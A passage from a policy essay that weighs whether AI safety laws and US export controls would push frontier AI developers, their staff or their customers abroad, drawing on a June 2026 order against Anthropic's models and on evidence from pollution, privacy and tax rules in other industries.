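Both writers make a good case against a sudden departure by a whole company. Leaving in pieces would be easier.

One objection to Woodruff's account is that the government lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and might be just as relaxed about a developer leaving. Woodruff answers that chip sales bring profits home and officials can stop them later, whereas a developer that has left is hard to bring back. This difference makes a crackdown on a departing developer more likely than the chip policy suggests.

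A second objection concerns weights. Woodruff writes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, but American rules do not generally require a licence to send a closed model's weights to an ally. But the Commerce Department could impose such a requirement very quickly, as it did for Anthropic's two models in June, and would have a stronger legal case than it had then because the weights would be leaving the country.

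A company could also move its headquarters and keep renting American computers. Leicht thinks the government could easily cut this off, but the legal route is less clear because the November 2026 rule on remote access was not written for computers already running in the United States. The emergency law fits better, since renting a computer to a foreign company is a transaction with a foreigner. A company that kept all its computers in America would still be largely within reach of American law.

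A developer would most plausibly leave the United States by putting its new data centres abroad. If its computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, and every new chip went abroad, about 70% of its capacity would be outside the United States after one year. No developer could do this in practice, because most of its contracts are for American sites. But at the same growth rate, putting even a third of new capacity abroad would bring the foreign share to nearly a third within a few years.

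Woodruff expects a backlash against even a gradual move abroad, but so far Washington has mostly helped American companies build overseas. In 2025 the Trump administration supported OpenAI's plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and its latest chip rule exempts qualifying American companies from new licence requirements in five countries. Leicht wants allied governments to encourage more such projects with tax breaks, fast permits, contracts and looser copyright rules, and to present them to Washington as investment in American companies.

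A data centre abroad gives the host country some power over the developer, but the United States keeps some too, because the developer will still need American permission to get replacement chips. However, training abroad weakens any safety rule that covers only models trained in the United States.

Individual employees can leave most easily. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, though trade secret law forbids employees to take code or weights. Yann LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to start a company based in Paris. Foreign employers could find many recruits. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American developers were born abroad.

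Woodruff doubts that what these people remember would be enough to compete. That is probably true while they lack chips, but a wealthy Gulf state could supply both money and data centres. A requirement to test models gives foreign researchers little reason to leave, but they would have a very good reason under an order like the one in June, which at first barred Anthropic's foreign staff from their own company's models.

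Woodruff's argument also applies only to the federal government, because California cannot stop a developer from moving to Texas and the EU cannot make developers sell in its market.

### What other industries did

Nobody has measured how AI safety laws affect where developers work, because the laws are too new. Economists have studied similar choices in other industries.

The closest match to a rule on where companies may train models is American air-pollution law, which is stricter in counties that fail federal air-quality standards. The economists Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson compared factory openings in polluting industries in these counties with those in other counties from 1963 to 1992, and found that the stricter rules reduced the number of new plants by 26% to 45%.

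Most of those factories only had to move to another county. Rema Hanna studied moves abroad, using data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. She found that the rules led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The two results measure different things, but together they suggest that companies avoid a local rule much more readily than a national one.

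Data centres resemble factories because developers choose new sites all the time and can sell the output anywhere. A strict state rule on training could therefore send many new data centres to other states. A national rule would probably have a smaller effect, particularly if American export controls limited the chips that developers could use abroad. Laws like SB 53, which apply wherever the computers are, should have little effect on where developers build data centres.

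Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is a better comparison for product withdrawal. Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Android store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half. The study mainly compares the store before and after the law, so other changes in the store may explain part of the result.

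These figures are a stronger warning about small developers than about frontier developers. Most apps earn little or nothing, so even a day of legal work can cost more than such an app is worth. A $5 million audit, by contrast, would cost Anthropic about 0.014% of its yearly sales. The American state laws mostly spare small developers.

The best evidence on whether companies move their headquarters comes from taxes. Johannes Voget compared 140 multinationals that had moved their headquarters to another country, mostly within about a decade, with 1,943 that had not. Some countries taxed foreign profits when a company brought them home. He found that raising that tax by ten percentage points increased the share of companies that moved by 2.2 percentage points, or about a third.

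Companies do respond to taxes, but fewer than 7% of the sample had moved at all. Tax is also an unusually strong reason to move, because moving headquarters can end the charge permanently. A safety law tied to sales still applies after a move. A safety law that costs the same as a tax should therefore cause fewer moves, unless it applies only to companies headquartered in a particular place.

### When customers leave instead

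A developer can lose its market without relocating. When the June 2026 export order made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, foreign customers learned that the US government could cut off their access to a model overnight. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using. Gartner overlooked Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, though that ban affected only one country.

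Rivals immediately advertised the difference. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The advertising clearly responded to the order, but the companies must already have been working on these products, because training a model takes more than a day.

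In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends programmers' requests to whichever model they choose. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in 2026 they accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models there.

This is good evidence that programmers will switch, but not that the June order made them. Most of the growth probably came before the order, and low prices would explain much of it. OpenRouter also attracts people who like to compare models, while large companies tend to buy directly from a developer or through a cloud marketplace. The figure measures text processed, not money spent, so a cheap model that handles routine work can have a large share of traffic but a small share of sales.

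By its own accounts, Anthropic took in more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half. Foreign sales might have grown even faster without the order, but the total does not suggest that customers left in large numbers.

Governments can't switch as quickly, though some want to. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said after the shutdown that it was "never a good idea to have one option". *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects similar complaints from British, French, German and Finnish politicians. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had already proposed a plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, so the shutdown strengthened an existing policy.

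That plan aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The world's AI computing capacity more than triples every year, though part of that growth comes from better chips. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strict standard of European control, according to Nolan. Europe is therefore unlikely to replace American developers soon. Leicht told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration hesitate, but that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses.

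A safety rule is weaker when users can fall back on a model it doesn't cover. In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put Chinese developers about six months behind the American frontier. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. A hospital or bank that switches to an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Washington does. But the model's users lose any protection that depends on a developer watching for misuse, blocking dangerous requests or correcting faults centrally, unless whoever runs the model provides it.

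Some safety requirements are much more likely than others to drive customers to another supplier. Customers would hardly notice an outside audit or better protection for model weights, and some would pay more for a model that had both. A review before release delays a new model but leaves the old one working. If every developer selling in a country faced the same review, customers there would gain little by switching to another commercial supplier, though they could still download an open model. A sudden shutdown takes away a model that customers already depend on, and barring foreigners from using a model gives every customer abroad a reason to find a second supplier, even if officials never do it again.
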